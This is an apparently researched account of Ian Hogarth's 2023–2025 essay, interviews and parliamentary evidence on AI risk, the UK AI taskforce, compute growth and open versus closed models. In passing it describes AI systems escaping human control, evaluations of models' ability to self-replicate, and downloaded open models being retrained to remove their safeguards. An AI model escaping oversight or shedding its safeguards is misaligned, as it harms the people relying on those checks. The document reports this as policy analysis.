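# Ian Hogarth's interviews and public talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2025

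## The 2023 essay and Hogarth's appointment

Ian Hogarth is a British technology investor who helped found Songkick, a concert-listings start-up, and Plural, a venture capital fund. He has invested in more than 50 AI start-ups. With the investor Nathan Benaich he also wrote the State of AI Report, an annual survey of AI research, business and politics that began in 2018. In April 2023 the Financial Times published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", in which he warned that a race among a few companies could destroy humanity. In June the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce, and he has chaired the government's AI safety body since then. He wrote the essay before he had to answer to ministers, which makes it the natural baseline for his later interviews and talks.

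### The essay

Several AI companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually understood as a system that can do most mental work at least as well as a person. Hogarth thought the acronym understated how significant such a system would be, so he called it God-like AI. *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, Al-Sibai's article for the news site Futurism, quotes his definition of the term as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. This definition is more demanding than the usual one for AGI. Many researchers would call a program AGI if it could do any office job, but such a program might still be far from able to transform the world by itself. A forecast for AGI therefore doesn't establish when God-like AI will arrive, though Hogarth treated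 the two terms as synonyms.

Hogarth wrote that God-like AI could escape human control or understanding and "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", but he didn't estimate how likely this was. Destruction here means extinction, the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Obsolescence might leave people alive but with little say in how the world runs. Writers on AI often use the broader phrase "existential risk", which covers extinction and also permanent ruin short of it. The difference matters for Hogarth's later interviews because the interviewer, not Hogarth, sometimes uses the broader phrase.

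Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, reproduced the passage of the essay in which Hogarth explained how a machine could kill everyone. He described two paths to disaster. AI already harms particular groups of people, and a more powerful system could rapidly affect all life on Earth. He illustrated the second with a story that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told in a 2021 Reith lecture for the BBC. In the story, the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic. Its officials know that a badly specified objective is dangerous, so they require that the by-products be non-toxic and not harm fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everybody slowly dies.

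Nobody in Russell's story means harm. The machine does exactly what the officials asked, but they left out a condition that none of them had thought to write down. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, not merely what they specify. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers misuse, accidents and other harms. The story has an obvious limit as an argument for extinction risk, because it assumes a machine able to invent such a catalyst and an organisation that releases it without working out what it does to the air. Russell's lesson about objectives still holds, but the story doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

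The most striking remark Hogarth reported about AI timelines came from a machine learning researcher he knew, who told him that AGI could arrive "from now onwards". Al-Sibai took this to mean that the field was on the brink of AGI, but it could also mean that AGI had become possible at any time without being imminent. Hogarth added that this was "not a universal view" and that estimates ranged from a decade to half a century or more. He wrote that God-like AI was not here yet and that its arrival was exceptionally hard to predict, and he gave no date of his own.

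Hogarth wrote that he asked the researcher whether someone who believed this should be warning people. He thought the researcher was struggling with the responsibility but "seemed pulled along by the rapidity of progress". Hogarth then thought of his four-year-old son and went from shock to anger. He included himself among the people responsible because he was an investor in the industry he was criticising.

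Two years earlier, the State of AI Report (2021), by Benaich and Hogarth, had described a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She estimated when someone would be able and willing to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Her core assumption was that a neural network trained with about as much computation as a human brain uses would probably be transformative. She then projected how fast computing would get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, and arrived at a median of 2052. Hogarth did not say how much earlier, if at all, his own estimate became after his talk with the researcher.

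Hogarth had better evidence for what he said about alignment, because he had helped count the people working on it. For the 2021 edition, the report's team found fewer than 100 people working on long-term alignment at seven leading organisations, including academic groups. The count excluded safety research on nearer-term problems. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had the largest and most established team. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had just founded, had the largest share of its staff working on alignment, at 42%, though a high percentage is easier to reach at a small new company. Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, which he disclosed at the end of the report.

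In October 2022, Benaich and Hogarth (2022) estimated in *Welcome to State of AI Report 2022* that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, and compared this with the previous year's figure of under 100 alignment researchers. Some of the rise may come from the change of label, since "safety researchers" is a wider category. The earlier count also covered universities as well as companies. Even so, the number of specialists was probably growing fast when Hogarth complained in his 2023 essay that there were too few of them.

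Hogarth's argument did not depend on the number of safety staff staying the same, because even a tripling would not be reassuring if the systems they study improved faster. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a proposal by researchers who want a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, cites his essay for the claim that progress in capabilities had substantially outpaced progress in safety research. It also credits him with the explanation that the gap persists because companies cannot stop racing one another, even though they know that what they are building could be very dangerous. On that account, better intentions inside one company would not be enough, and someone outside the race has to act.

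Hogarth wanted governments to intervene. He objected to "a small group of private companies without democratic oversight" making decisions that might affect every life on Earth. He wanted the leaders of the labs to answer questions under oath, and he proposed an international research body similar to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund jointly. According to Longreads, he also urged the companies to spend more on alignment research, collaborate instead of competing and accept some form of government oversight.

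Others had proposed a "CERN for AI" before Hogarth. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists him among several writers who had done so since 2022, and explains the reasoning. Big physics projects have fixed costs that no university and only some countries can afford, so states pool their money, and advanced AI is becoming similarly expensive. A private company that develops a very powerful system also has a greater problem of legitimacy than an international body would. Safety and security may also be easier to arrange in one place than in many.

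But a CERN for AI could just as well work on clean energy and medical research, and a joint laboratory slows nobody down if companies remain free to race ahead outside it. To address this, the draft treaty would also prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, the calculation used to build a model. It draws on Hogarth's diagnosis, but its remedy is much harsher than an invitation to collaborate.

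Hogarth did not expect much of this to happen soon. He thought the race would go on, and that it would probably take "a major misuse event — a catastrophe — to wake up the public and governments". Misuse means people doing harm with AI on purpose, whereas everyone in Russell's ocean story means well. Hogarth feared the unintended kind of disaster most, but expected to see one caused by misuse first. His forecast about governments soon proved wrong in his own country. The British government committed £100 million to an AI taskforce in the same month, without a catastrophe to prompt it, and by June it had asked Hogarth to run the taskforce.

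### The appointment

The UK government announced his appointment on 18 June 2023 in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose AI systems trained on very large data sets. Hogarth was to report directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. The government based the new taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised the new body the same delegated authority so that its chair could make decisions quickly.

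The taskforce's first job was to do safety research ahead of an international AI safety summit that Britain was to host later that year. It was also to inform work on international "guardrails", such as shared safety and security standards. AI companies had promised it early or priority access to their models so that it could build better tests of what the models can do. Ministers had committed the initial £100 million before Hogarth arrived.

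Hogarth's statement in the notice shares one point with the essay, that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". He did not mention extinction or slowing down. Sunak spoke of growing the economy and of British leadership in "AI safety and development", which does not suggest a government that wanted to slow the race. The notice is not evidence that Hogarth had changed his mind, because a minister's press office decides the purpose of such a notice, and repeating that AI might destroy the human race would not have suited this one.

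Hogarth was more direct on Twitter. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by someone unconnected to the taskforce, reproduces part of his thread. He asked AI specialists and safety researchers anywhere in the world to get in touch if they wanted to "build out state capacity in AI safety", and wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". State capacity is a government's own expertise and means to understand a technology and act on it without relying on what companies say.

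That last sentence was clearer than the official position. The day after the announcement, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells asked in *What's the rush* whether the taskforce was meant to develop sovereign capabilities, meaning British command of the technology, and try AI out in public services, or to do research on safety. He doubted that there was money for both, and wondered how the work would fit with an academic centre on ethical and trustworthy AI that was receiving £31 million at the same time. His question was fair, because in the notice the government promised both to build British capabilities in foundation models and to tackle their dangers. Hogarth's thread suggests which job he thought he had taken, but his tweets did not settle the taskforce's remit.

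The body later developed the kind of state capacity Hogarth had called for. By November 2026, now called the AI Security Institute, it described itself as a research organisation that tests leading AI systems before release, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

In the essay, Hogarth had asked for questioning under oath, which is compulsory, but the Institute works by consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the labs' goodwill. They still judge it highly effective and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but they warn that the access it depends on has come under threat.

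### Names and terms of office

The body has had four names, and Hogarth has chaired it under all of them.

| Name | Period |
|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | June to September 2023, under Hogarth |
| Frontier AI Taskforce | September to November 2023 |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 to February 2025 |
| AI Security Institute | Since February 2025 |

The second name refers to frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their day. The change from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025 came with a stated emphasis on serious risks with security implications. SC Magazine UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security* lists cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse among the Institute's concerns, and quotes Hogarth as chair under the new name. For such risks, testers want to know a model's "uplift", meaning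 how much it helps someone do harm beyond what they could manage without it.

The UK government's official register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, divides Hogarth's time as chair into three entries: 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, 12 December 2024 to 9 February 2025, and, under the new name, 10 February to 9 December 2025. The last two together cover almost exactly a year, so they look like a single one-year extension split by the renaming. Some databases wrongly end his chairmanship in February 2025, an easy mistake to make from the second entry.

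The register also shows that he remained a partner at Plural and chair of Phasecraft, a quantum software company, though he agreed to sell shareholdings that conflicted with the post.

The government last updated that register in February 2025, and it lists no term after December 2025. Hogarth was still chair in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute's website listed him with Jade Leung as vice-chair and Henry de Zoete as director. The government had announced Leung's appointment on 23 September 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had been the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

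## Press and broadcast interviews before the November 2023 summit

Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, published an interview with Hogarth on 21 May 2023, five weeks after the essay and four weeks before the government announced his appointment. After becoming chair of the taskforce, he spoke to the BBC in July and to TIME magazine in August. Journalists paraphrased much of what he told them, including nearly everything about extinction.

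### Before he took office

Aaron Bastani interviewed Hogarth for Novara Media. The summary in *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (Novara Media, 2023) mentions two worries, that AI could automate millions of jobs and that an AGI could increase its own intelligence. It describes the second as a "grave concern" for Hogarth.

Hogarth had made the second point in the essay, writing that someone would eventually work out how to remove people from the process by which AI learns, and that by then it might be too late, according to extracts in the Effective Altruism Forum post *FT*. The reasoning is that a system that improves itself also gets better at making the next improvement. Its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could check them, leaving people no time to notice and correct faults.

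Novara added that political elites had so far ignored this prospect. That was already out of date in Britain, where the government had funded its taskforce the month before. Because the statement is Novara's, it doesn't show whether Hogarth had overlooked the money or thought it inadequate. Novara also listed questions about when, if ever, AGI might arrive and whether capitalism makes the risks better or worse. The list shows what Bastani was interested in but doesn't include Hogarth's answers.

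### Jobs and everyday harms

The BBC interview opened a week of AI coverage on 17 July 2023, according to *BBC News launches week-long focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a notice from AIB, a broadcasters' association. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, interviewed Hogarth when he was five weeks into his role, according to TechInformed. The Financial Gazette, a Zimbabwean newspaper, reprinted her article as *‘Inevitable’ jobs will be more automated, says new AI adviser*.

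Kleinman put jobs first, as the headline suggests. She reported Hogarth as saying it was "inevitable" that more jobs would become increasingly automated, quoting only that one word. She also quoted him as saying there would be "winners or losers on a global basis". According to AIB, he also told her that "we've got to think about how to protect British jobs". He didn't forecast how many jobs would be lost, or whether total employment would fall.

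Alongside Hogarth's remarks, Kleinman reported that BT, the telecoms company, expected to shed around 10,000 staff by the end of the decade because of AI, and that Goldman Sachs had pointed out that 60% of current jobs did not exist in 1940. The second figure is some reason to doubt that automation leaves people permanently without work, but it doesn't answer Hogarth's worry about where the jobs will be. New occupations could appear in California while the old ones disappear in Britain. The figure also covers about eighty years, so it doesn't show that new occupations would appear soon enough for the people who lose their jobs.

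Kleinman reported two examples of harm in her own words: police using AI might arrest the wrong person, and AI might generate malicious code that increases cybercrime. The first involves trusting a system that makes a mistake and the second involves criminal misuse, but neither requires anything like God-like AI. Hogarth also said that data centres' energy needs would add up to "a tremendous carbon footprint".

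Hogarth also didn't want Britain to miss the benefits of AI. Kleinman gave several examples from medicine, such as finding new antibiotics, and reported that Hogarth had once built a tool that could identify signs of breast cancer in scans.

### Extinction risk and timelines

Kleinman wrote, without quoting Hogarth, that he thought people should not dismiss expert warnings that AI could become an existential threat, even though experts disagree about this. "Existential threat" may be her phrase, and it isn't clear which of them brought up the disagreement.

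Taken at face value, this is a much weaker statement than the one in the April essay, where Hogarth issued the warning himself. Someone can believe that a warning deserves a hearing and still think it is probably wrong. But a single paraphrased sentence is poor evidence that he had become less worried, because he may have said much more than Kleinman had room for.

The trade site Verdict relied on the same BBC interview when it reported, more emphatically, that Hogarth "refused to dismiss" the warnings. Alongside the BBC material, it also printed his remark that AI safety had been "under-resourced". That remark comes from the government's June announcement, so it isn't evidence that he raised safety funding with Kleinman.

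TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) quoted the essay's warning about "obsolescence or destruction" and then reported that the taskforce would give priority to near-term risks. Hogarth gave the example of cyberattacks. He said companies were investing enormous sums in better coding tools, and the same tools would help people develop attacks. TIME reported that the taskforce would also focus on biosecurity, because AI might make it easier to design and synthesise dangerous pathogens.

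These priorities don't contradict the essay, in which Hogarth had already predicted that a catastrophe caused by misuse would probably come before governments acted. They are also weak evidence of which danger he thought was worst, because there was a practical reason for them. A new team with a summit in November could test whether an existing model helped a hacker, but it couldn't test a superintelligent system that nobody had built.

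Neither Kleinman nor TIME published an AGI forecast from Hogarth, and "near-term" isn't one. He came closest when he told TIME how he had formed his view of the future. As an investor, he had spent time with people building AI companies, who had shown him things about where the world was heading that "just weren't really visible in any public setting". This had made him "quite uncomfortable". Insiders probably see new abilities before the public does. But founders also have reason to impress investors with how fast they are moving, and nobody outside those conversations can check what Hogarth heard.

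### What he expected of the state

Hogarth told Kleinman that the taskforce would help the government "to better understand the risks associated with these frontier AI systems". According to AIB, he also discussed how to "really hold these [AI] companies to account in an appropriate way". That remark does not specify what form accountability would take, whereas the essay had called for the leaders of the labs to answer questions under oath.

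Hogarth would not tell Kleinman how he intended to spend the £100 million, but he said the test of his success would be whether "the average person in the UK starts to feel a benefit from AI". This is an odd test for someone in charge of AI safety, because the average person would feel nothing if the taskforce prevented a disaster, and might feel a benefit from a company's useful new product even if the taskforce had achieved nothing.

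The test makes more sense against the taskforce's full remit. BusinessCloud, a technology news site, reported in September that safety research was only one part of the mission. The others were to find new uses for AI in the public sector and to strengthen British capabilities. A patient who got a diagnosis sooner would count as a success for the public-sector part. The BBC was also interested in the benefits: it called the six-minute audio version of the interview *Can the UK be an AI superpower?*

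Kleinman also asked Hogarth about access to computing power. Emma McClenaghan, who ran an AI start-up in Northern Ireland, told her the company had waited five months for a grant to buy a single GPU, the specialised chip used to train AI. Elon Musk had reportedly just bought 10,000. Kleinman suggested that such chips could be part of national infrastructure, like roads or electricity cables, and wrote that Hogarth thought this "could be the way forward".

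Hogarth predicted that states would "see their role in directing critical AI infrastructure in a new way". This might mean buying chips for researchers and start-ups, or controlling who can use the chips that companies own. He also called the infrastructure a "fundamental building block for the next generation of innovation", which fits the first reading better. Cheaper chips for start-ups would do nothing to slow the race he had complained about in the essay, although safety researchers could use public computers too.

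According to AIB, Hogarth also wanted Europe to grow its technology companies instead of selling them, citing the sales of Skype to eBay and DeepMind to Google. McClenaghan, by contrast, hoped an American technology giant would buy her firm. Hogarth had an investor's interest in the question, since his fund backs start-ups. The DeepMind sale matters for safety as well as growth because it put one of the world's leading AI laboratories under a foreign parent company. Hogarth told Kleinman he did not think Britain was too late.

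### Whether a state can afford safety research

Hogarth told TIME that the taskforce was "the most significant effort globally, in any nation-state, at tackling AI safety". The magazine doubted whether the taskforce's budget of £100 million ($126 million) would go far. OpenAI had raised $300 million in its latest funding round, and Google had spent $39.5 billion on research and development in 2022, more than 300 times the taskforce's budget.

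Hogarth agreed that Britain could not compete with the technology giants at training the most capable models, because "people are spending $100 million just on a single training run". The taskforce's budget of $126 million would have paid for only one such run. But he thought a government could contribute to safety research, which he called "much less capital-intensive".

TIME's comparisons don't refute this. Google's research budget covers everything Google develops, and OpenAI was raising money to build and sell products. The useful comparison would be with those companies' spending on safety, which TIME didn't give. Hogarth's claim is also plausible on its face. Testing a finished model requires skilled staff and enough computing power to run it, but the company has already paid for the training.

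That last condition is the weak point of the argument. If a company refuses to share its model, a government that wants to study an equally capable one has to train its own, and frontier safety research then costs the state as much as the development it was meant to check.

TIME explained why AI labs might hesitate to share a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Weights are easy to copy, so a lab that shares them could lose its trade secrets or let a dangerous model spread. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised access to their models in June, but when TIME asked two months later what the government had actually secured, Hogarth declined to give details.

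Hogarth sounded more confident in the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report* of 7 September, the day TIME last updated its article. He wrote that the companies had "already committed to giving us deep model access", so that the taskforce's researchers would be free to evaluate models. The two accounts are compatible, because the companies could have committed to access without yet providing it. "Deep" is also vague. Researchers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack by typing questions into it, but they normally need the weights to study the calculations inside it. Hogarth may have kept quiet because the negotiations were unfinished or because the terms were confidential. Either way, readers could not judge the condition on which his argument about cost depended.

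Staff were the other large expense. TIME noted that the best machine learning researchers could earn several million dollars a year. The taskforce's whole budget would have paid 42 of them for one year at $3 million each. Hogarth told TIME that he was finding people who would work for much less. He said some researchers had been waiting for a chance to do "this kind of public service", and he found it inspiring that people would "take a real pay cut".

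Hogarth worked without pay, but he could afford to because he had made his fortune investing in AI. Jade Leung is a better example of financial sacrifice, since she took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023 (Perrigo, 2024, *Jade Leung*).

But Hogarth was describing the people who had agreed to join. According to TIME, he said neither budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier to attracting talent. The taskforce's second progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), called persuading leading researchers to join the "hardest challenge". The report, dated 30 October, also acknowledged that the government could not compete on pay.

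### Safety money and alignment research

Hogarth had complained in the essay that too few people worked on alignment, but the £100 million had a much broader purpose. In a written statement to the UK Parliament that September, the government said the money was to "help the UK adopt the next generation of safe AI". The remit also included public-sector uses and British capabilities, so some of the money was for work other than safety research.

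Excluding work on cyber and biological risks narrows the share further. Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is research on misuse, because a model that did exactly what its user intended could be very helpful to a terrorist. This work is valuable, but it doesn't address the kind of accident in Russell's ocean story.

Some alignment specialists did join the taskforce. In its first progress report, Hogarth announced that David Krueger, who led a Cambridge research group on deep learning and alignment, would help plan the research programme. Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, joined the advisory board. The taskforce also partnered with ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep operating without human help.

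ARC Evals' work is much closer to the risk described in the essay, that AI systems could escape human control. It is a way to detect a dangerous ability, but alignment researchers also have to find out how to make a system with that ability pursue the right goals. Independent tests could help them by showing where current methods fail. Hogarth argued that government should do this testing because companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

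It is unknown how much of the money would go to alignment, because Hogarth wouldn't discuss his spending plans with Kleinman and TIME published no breakdown. He had also urged the companies to spend more on alignment themselves, so even a large share would have addressed only part of his complaint. The taskforce had no power to make companies fix faults it found in their models.

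## Evidence to the House of Lords, September 2023

On 12 September 2023, five days after the taskforce's first progress report, Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. It was the first hearing in an inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) is a full transcript, so unlike the BBC and TIME interviews, it makes clear which words were Hogarth's and what he had been asked. Three other witnesses sat with him: Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI; and Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that publishes its models for others to use.

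Hogarth did not mention extinction, and nobody asked him about it. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, had limited the inquiry to the next three years at the start of the session. The committee later put the likelihood of existential risk at "non-zero", but not within those three years, according to Parallel Parliament's record of a Lords debate, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. His silence is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He did repeat the essay's claim that companies and countries were racing to build very powerful systems whose capabilities "have run ahead of our ability to make them safe".

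### How fast AI would grow

Lord Hall asked the witnesses to separate hype from reality over the next three years. Hogarth said that if he had to choose, he would call AI underhyped, because exponential growth always surprises people. As evidence, he said that the compute available to a given model had grown 100-million-fold in a decade and might grow by as much as another million-fold in the next. He expected the growth to continue because there was so much money to make. Investors had put $20 million into companies trying to build superintelligent AI a decade earlier, and had now put in $20 billion.

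A 100-million-fold increase over 120 months is about 26.6 doublings, or one every 4.5 months. A million-fold increase over the same length of time is 19.9 doublings, or about one every six months. So even Hogarth's upper figure implied a slowdown, from just over sixfold growth a year to fourfold. Over the three years Lord Hall had asked about, fourfold annual growth would still multiply compute by 64.

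Growth has been close to this so far. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogarth on the past decade | 6.3 times | 4.5 months | 100 million times |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months | About 10 million times, if it continued |
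| Hogarth's upper figure for the next decade | 4 times | 6 months | 1 million times |

Epoch's average includes more than three years before Hogarth spoke, so individual models are a better test of his forecast. The table *Compute-intensive models* gives an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. That is 22 times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 23 months earlier, or fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is only slightly higher than for Grok-3, so the growth rate from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is just under fourfold a year. Either way, growth up to mid-2025 was roughly at Hogarth's upper figure or above it.

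This will be much harder to sustain until 2033. Hogarth told the committee that a frontier model cost about $100 million to train. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If that continued for ten years, a dollar would buy 54 times as much compute, and a training run with a million times the compute would cost about $1.9 trillion. That is around twice the industry's current annual investment in AI, which Epoch AI puts at close to $1 trillion. Developers have also been training their models for longer, but Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile around 2027. Hogarth therefore probably needed to qualify his million-fold figure with "as much as".

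Hogarth cited "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that methods that make the most of growing compute work best in the long run. Sutton's argument is a reason to expect more capable models, but it doesn't establish how much compute any particular ability needs. Hogarth told the committee only to expect "some pretty breathtaking capabilities", and none of this is a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

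### How many companies would keep up

Lord Hall then asked whether fewer and fewer companies and countries would be able to afford this growth. Hogarth called this a hard question, because compute was also getting cheaper. Building the most advanced model costs more each year, but matching last year's model costs less. He said there was one model at the scale of GPT-3 when OpenAI trained it, and there "must be" more than 100 now. He predicted there would be about ten at the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2024.

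The forecast was a good one, since Hogarth's figure of ten falls between a generous count of about 13 models and a strict count of five. Epoch AI later identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about 13 of which were out by the end of June 2024. These came from eight developers, including Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. But that threshold is only about half of GPT-4's estimated compute. Only five of the 13, including GPT-4 itself, have estimates at least as high as GPT-4's, and all five came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The estimates are rough, since Epoch inferred several of them from test scores, a method that is typically wrong by a factor of about two.

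His figure for GPT-3 was probably too high. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* lists 32 models above 10²³ operations by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 likely. GPT-3 used about three times that threshold. But he was right about the direction. Brooks mentioned that the government of Abu Dhabi had funded an open model that rivalled GPT-3.5 and had been released only the week before.

Brooks drew a different lesson from that example. He thought the attention on ever larger models obscured changes that would matter at least as much for the economy: free base models, versions specialised for one task, and models small enough for a smartphone. He and Hogarth were mostly answering different questions. A small business may well gain more from a cheap specialised model than from the next GPT, but Hogarth wanted to know what the most powerful systems could do and how safe it was for them to spread.

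### Why the state needed its own experts

When Baroness Harding asked what the taskforce was for, Hogarth said its core objective was state capacity. He returned to Innes's example of how Britain came to regulate fertility treatment. The first birth from in vitro fertilisation was in 1978, and Parliament passed a law to regulate it in 1990, after an inquiry led by Mary Warnock. Hogarth thought this had gone well because the public sector and the universities understood the technology. In AI, leading researchers such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had left academia for start-ups, where they could raise enough money for computing power and data. Private companies therefore both defined the frontier and assessed its safety.

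As in the progress report, Hogarth didn't want the government to rely on companies "marking their own homework". But he did not accuse them of doing this in bad faith. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a summary of its safety tests, called a "system card", which he described as a "really earnest effort".

Hogarth also argued that the British state had knowledge the companies lacked. It already employed experts on cyberattacks and biological attacks, but they had not been working with the people who built the models. His advisory board brought the two groups together. It included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, as well as Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser.

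This second argument does more to show that the tester has to be a government. An independent auditor could also stop companies marking their own homework, but it wouldn't have access to state secrets about weapons. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the committee that November, the Technology Secretary, Donelan (2023), wrote that only governments could run evaluations on national security, because these required very sensitive knowledge and could get private companies into legal trouble. She added that the new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator.

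Hogarth said that when he arrived, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one researcher with a background in machine learning, who had dropped out of a PhD to advise the minister. Eleven weeks later he had ten people with experience at the frontier, from PhD level to professor. The private sector was offering such people ten times as much to stay. He called hiring them "a real challenge", though he had given TIME a more cheerful account.

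In July he had refused to tell the BBC how he would spend the £100 million. Now he said it would go "primarily" on recruiting AI researchers. When Harding remarked that this would buy quite a lot of them, he asked her how many he should have. Stowell pressed him on whether it was all for salaries, and he replied that he was only describing the spending so far. He didn't say how much would go to alignment research.

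He had told the BBC that his test of success was whether the average person started to feel a benefit from AI. He told Stowell that he also wanted people to feel safer. This is a better test because it includes safety, but people can feel safer without being safer, and a taskforce that uncovered serious dangers might well make them feel less safe.

### Harding and Lawrence on the taskforce's expertise

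Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She added that Warnock "was a philosopher, not a biologist", which was awkward for Hogarth, who had just cited the Warnock inquiry to argue for technical expertise. He asked for patience because he was only 11 weeks in, and promised more appointments. He also said Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, could speak for patients who had diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT. Her appointment broadened the board's experience but did not add an ethicist, and Harding urged Hogarth to keep thinking about the broader social questions.

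Harding was also "struggling to see" how a team made up only of AI researchers could build guardrails. Hogarth answered that the team already included security experts as well, and that start-ups had taught him to focus: "If you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing." The summit was seven weeks away. He denied that he was neglecting the benefits of AI and said he was addressing national security first. To show that security affects ordinary people, he cited WannaCry, the ransomware attack that disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and cost £90 million.

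His reply is a fair defence of the order in which he hired people. It is less convincing about guardrails, because deciding which risks the public should have to accept is not a technical question, and machine learning researchers and intelligence officers have no special authority to answer it. Donelan's November letter moved partly towards Harding's position. She described the Institute's work as "sociotechnical" and suggested that it might build tools to check training data for bias and ways for the public to contribute to risk assessments.

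Lawrence supported the taskforce but was "a little annoyed" to hear Hogarth talk about a lack of expertise in government. He said that he had been working with government for seven years and was himself at the frontier. He also mentioned two research hubs, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and one on responsible AI, that had each received £30 million of public money. He thought the taskforce's budget was small compared with the roughly £7 billion a year that UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, had to spend. He said the taskforce's £100 million was for five years, which would make it about 0.3% of the funder's budget over that period.

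Hogarth never answered Lawrence, because the discussion moved on to the Turing Institute. Both men may have been right. According to a footnote in the transcript, Lawrence's work for government had been on advisory bodies, whereas Hogarth was counting specialists inside the department. Government needs people to test models as well as advisers to tell ministers about the risks. Lawrence's complaint is stronger as a warning against ignoring the people and projects that the state was already funding.

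He also had a practical worry about how the taskforce was set up. He said a central team is good at bringing expertise into an organisation quickly but struggles to spread it to everyone else. At Amazon, where he had worked on the supply chain, machine learning specialists worked closely with the teams whose problems they were solving. He wondered why the security work wasn't in the Ministry of Defence. Hogarth's partnership with the intelligence agencies partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't help a hospital or a call centre learn to use AI.

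### Open and closed models

Anyone can download an open model and run or alter it on their own computers. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, keeps it on its own servers and controls who uses it. Hogarth called the choice between them one of the hardest problems and criticised both sides.

With closed models, outsiders don't know what data the company used for training, so they can't properly examine questions of copyright or bias. The leading company can also attract more customers, use their money to train a better model and move further ahead. Hogarth disliked monopolies and had sued Ticketmaster for anti-competitive behaviour when he ran his start-up. He also asked whether the government should feed sensitive taxpayer data into a system that an American company controls.

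But he warned against assuming that companies released open models out of altruism. Google had developed Android openly to catch up with Apple, and he thought Meta and Stability AI had business reasons for publishing their models too. He compared AI with gain-of-function research, in which scientists in secure laboratories make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. A closed model has something like an "off switch", whereas nobody can recall an open one. Criminals had already adapted open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. He said openness tends to speed up development, which he called "maybe the biggest structural challenge".

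Brooks agreed with much of this but insisted that "you can have open and safe". He accepted that responsibility becomes harder to assign when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds the product. He proposed several layers of protection. Developers could train a model to avoid harmful behaviour before releasing it, applications could filter requests and answers, and online platforms could detect harmful content. He expected governments to require an evaluation before the release of large models with dangerous new abilities.

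These layers protect ordinary users well but are much weaker against a determined criminal. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to remove its good behaviour and run it without any filter, leaving the platforms as the only remaining safeguard. Evaluation before release is therefore the most important of Brooks's safeguards, because it is the last chance to decide against publishing the model. He and Hogarth held similar views on this.

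Keeping one company's model closed also delays public access to its capabilities only until another company publishes a similar model. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

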